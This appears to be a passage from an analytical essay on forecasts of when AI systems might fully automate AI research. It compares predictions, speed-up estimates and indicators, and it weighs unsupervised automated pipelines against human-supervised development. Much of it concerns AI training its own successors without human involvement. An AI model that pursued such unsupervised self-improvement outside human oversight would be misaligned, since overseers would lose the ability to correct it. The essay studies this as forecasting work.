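The team in the first section's example tests whether worked solutions help a small model learn arithmetic. An *automated coder* could write the training code, start the runs and fix the crashes. An *automated researcher* could also decide that the idea was worth using the chips to test, recognize that the difference in scores was only noise, and choose what to try next. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means a system that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can, including handling the company's contracts and accounts.

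A developer could have an automated coder for years without an automated researcher if research taste proves hard to train. It could also automate its research before any AI system could replace its lawyers. A fully automated pipeline requires both an automated researcher and a developer willing to let it work unsupervised.

OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The Indian Express quotes the company as wanting a model that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment". The date is a goal, not a forecast, and an ambitious date helps a company attract staff and investors.

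The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports Jack Clark's odds that an AI system will be able to train a more powerful successor with no human involved. He puts the chance at 30% by 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. If the first figure covers all of 2027, he implies about a 43% chance that it happens in 2028 if it hasn't happened before.

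The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all predicted in November 2026 that one would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI.

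That definition leaves out the supervised developer, which has both people and AI. A company could reach this point and still do better research by keeping some of its people. The forecast therefore covers when full automation becomes workable, but not whether it outperforms supervised development.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the latest dates. It defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely, so the experts' median implies about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

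| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI trains a better successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Chan and colleagues | AI completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
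| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (superforecasters) |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. That standard is higher than the panel's, yet they expect AI to meet it about 20 years sooner, so the two groups also disagree about how fast AI will improve. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before METR published its findings on Anthropic, but that timing alone seems unlikely to explain a 20-year difference.

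### What the early dates rest on

Chan and colleagues forecast mid-2028 by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every three months since 2024. They call such extrapolations tentative, and the date depends heavily on the doubling time. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. A three-month project takes a person about 480 working hours, which is 30 times as long, or just under five doublings. Counting from April 2026, AI would be able to handle such projects in mid-2027 if the horizon doubles every three months, in late 2027 if it doubles every four, and in early 2029 if it returns to the earlier pace of doubling every seven.

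A model still fails half the time on projects at the limit of its horizon, so a chain of five, each depending on the one before, would succeed only about 3% of the time. A pipeline that runs unattended needs much greater reliability, or a good way to notice failures and start again.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, and their central dates range from February 2027 to mid-2028:

- Extending the recent rate of improvement in research taste gives July or September 2027.
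- Extending employees' reports of how much more productive AI makes them gives mid-2028.
- Extending the automation levels in Anthropic's research index gives late 2027.
- Extending the growth in research speed-up per point of capability gives July or December 2027.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate for today, gives February 2027.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on METR's findings or Anthropic's own figures, and an error in those would shift several dates together. The index is a particularly uncertain guide because it showed no work at AL5, its fully autonomous level, so there is no trend at that level to extrapolate.

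The possibility of a slowdown also lowers the overall chance. If the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 were 60% without a slowdown, and there were a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that delayed it past 2027, the overall chance would be 40%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance somewhat below 50% even if there is no slowdown. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a system existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown.

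### How much faster research would go

Forethought's interviews about a company with 30 fast AI copies of each employee are one of the few sources of numbers for the speed-up from full automation. The five researchers' answers vary more than the summary range of 2 to 20 suggests:

| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2 years | 1.5 |
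| | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 30 years' worth in 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in under 4 months | 10 |
| | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1 year | 3 |
| | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

The median speed-up over each researcher's shortest period is 3.3. Researcher 4 expects a tenfold burst, then only about twice the normal pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expect the speed-up to grow. In a race lasting a year or two, even a short burst could change who leads.

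Forethought also asked where the gains would come from. Researcher 3 thought that using staff and chips more sensibly could speed up a project 10- to 100-fold, while Researcher 4 said it didn't matter very much. Such wide disagreement among people who had done this work suggests that nobody had good evidence. The copies in the scenario also had the same skills as the employees they replaced, which meant assuming that removing people would not lower quality.

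Other estimates are higher. The 50-fold speed-up in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms, however, whereas the interviewees were judging AI progress as a whole. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's analysis for Forethought and Chan and colleagues' tenfold estimate both describe a speed-up that builds through feedback. In a 2025 survey, 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, according to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026). "Could" might mean a 5% chance or a 95% chance, so the survey is little help in estimating how large a speed-up to expect.

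All these estimates compare automated research with the pace before automation, but a supervised rival won't stay at that pace. The relative speed *m* is one speed-up divided by the other:

| Speed-up of the supervised rival | *m* if automation gives 2-fold | *m* if it gives 10-fold | *m* if it gives 20-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.7-fold | 1.2 | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| 5-fold | 0.4 | 2 | 4 |

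The middle row is probably the closest to the present. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. METR found that benchmark scores were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. People still direct this research, so a supervised developer has already made this gain. Google may be making a similar one. According to therandomarchivist's *2027*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up training and releases and that he expected more of this over the next year.

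Employees report far larger gains than 1.7-fold. According to The Indian Express, those using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. If both numbers were right, Amdahl's law would imply that more productive staff can't speed up about 55% of what sets the pace, such as waiting for experiments. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, so the self-reports are probably too high.

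There are other reasons to doubt them. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and said that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa reaches a lower minimum estimate with a less subjective argument. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code per person and argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make each researcher more than twice as productive.

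Anthropic describes futures with human-supervised and automated AI research, but it doesn't estimate how likely each is or consider a race between developers using the two approaches. Forecasting that race would require estimating how much each approach would speed up progress at the same date, with the same models available to both sides.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

Nobody can score these forecasts yet because their deadlines have not passed. Forecasts of the pace of AI progress are easier to check, and they have recently tended to be too low.

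According to Anthropic, Claude could complete tasks of about an hour and a half in March 2025 and 12 hours a year later, whereas the older trend of doubling every seven months would have predicted about five hours. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, said in its introduction that agents might match people on months-long research projects in under a decade. Chan and colleagues' extrapolation now puts this less than two years away.

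Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research also look too low. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7x or more by November below 4%. According to thezvi, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

However, these forecasts were wrong only if METR's central estimate is right. METR wouldn't be surprised if the whole acceleration were as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its speed-up would be 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would make the later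 improvement look steeper than it was. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team disagreed on some points.

Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR rules out faster growth in training compute at Anthropic as a cause of the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks other causes probably contributed. A forecaster who extends the whole trend as if AI doing research had caused it will overestimate how much AI speeds up its own development.

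Expected dates have also changed a lot in a short time. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. In August 2026 Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and until November Eli Lifland's median was around 2030. Lifland's median is now 2027, and the group says METR's report was the biggest single reason for its revised forecasts. thezvi thinks some people are overreacting to the report and others should have changed their minds months earlier. Lifland's median moved about three years largely because of one report, most of whose key evidence is secret, so it could move back after the next report.

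### What should change the estimate

The following observations are relevant to the four questions. The thresholds are rough judgements of what change would be meaningful, and "raise" and "lower" refer to the chance that an automated developer gets well ahead.

| Question | Number to watch | Latest figure | Would raise the chance | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it appear? | Share of Anthropic's measured research at AL5 | 0% in August 2026 | Above 5% | Still 0% at the end of 2027 |
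| Does it appear? | Successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human help | Over half | Below 10% | Still over half in late 2027 |
| Is it faster? | AI's compute multiplier against experts when it can't see the scoring method | 0.54 | Above 1 | Still below 0.6 with newer models |
| Does the gap last? | Lag of open models behind closed ones | 4 to 6 months | Above 8 months | Below 3 months |
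| Can it keep running? | Days per quarter with major training pauses at OpenAI | 25 of 92 | Below 5 | Above 30 |
| Can it keep running? | Waiting period before a new model may improve the next | 14 days, at Anthropic only | Anthropic drops it | A law requires 60 days or more |

Suppose an AL5 share above 5% by mid-2027 would be three times as likely if full automation is going to arrive by the end of 2028 as if it isn't. Seeing that share would raise the chance of a fully automated pipeline from 60% to 82%. The illustrative chance of a six-month lead would rise only from 10.5% to 14%, because a higher AL5 share doesn't show that unsupervised work is better than supervised work.

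The most useful evidence would be a direct measurement of *m* from an experiment, like the one proposed earlier, that compares teams of agents with and without human advice. Twice as much useful progress by the unsupervised team would be strong evidence for a large lead, and 20% less would be strong evidence against one.

Todd also suggests watching the price of compute. If algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly, each chip does more valuable work and should cost more to rent. Human-supervised developers with better models would also push up the price, so a rise would indicate faster progress but not whether the research was fully automated.

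Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. The company said in August that it hadn't reached this threshold, and METR's central estimate for October is close to it. In November, McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stands, according to ETV Bharat. If that report found a speed-up closer to 1.3 times than 2 times, the forecast dates in 2027 would lose much of their support.

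The other test, Clark's, is whether any AI system can build its own successor by the end of 2028. If none can, ForkLog reports, he would conclude that the current approach has a flaw and that people will have to invent something new. Developers that had kept their human researchers would then be better placed than those that had let them go.
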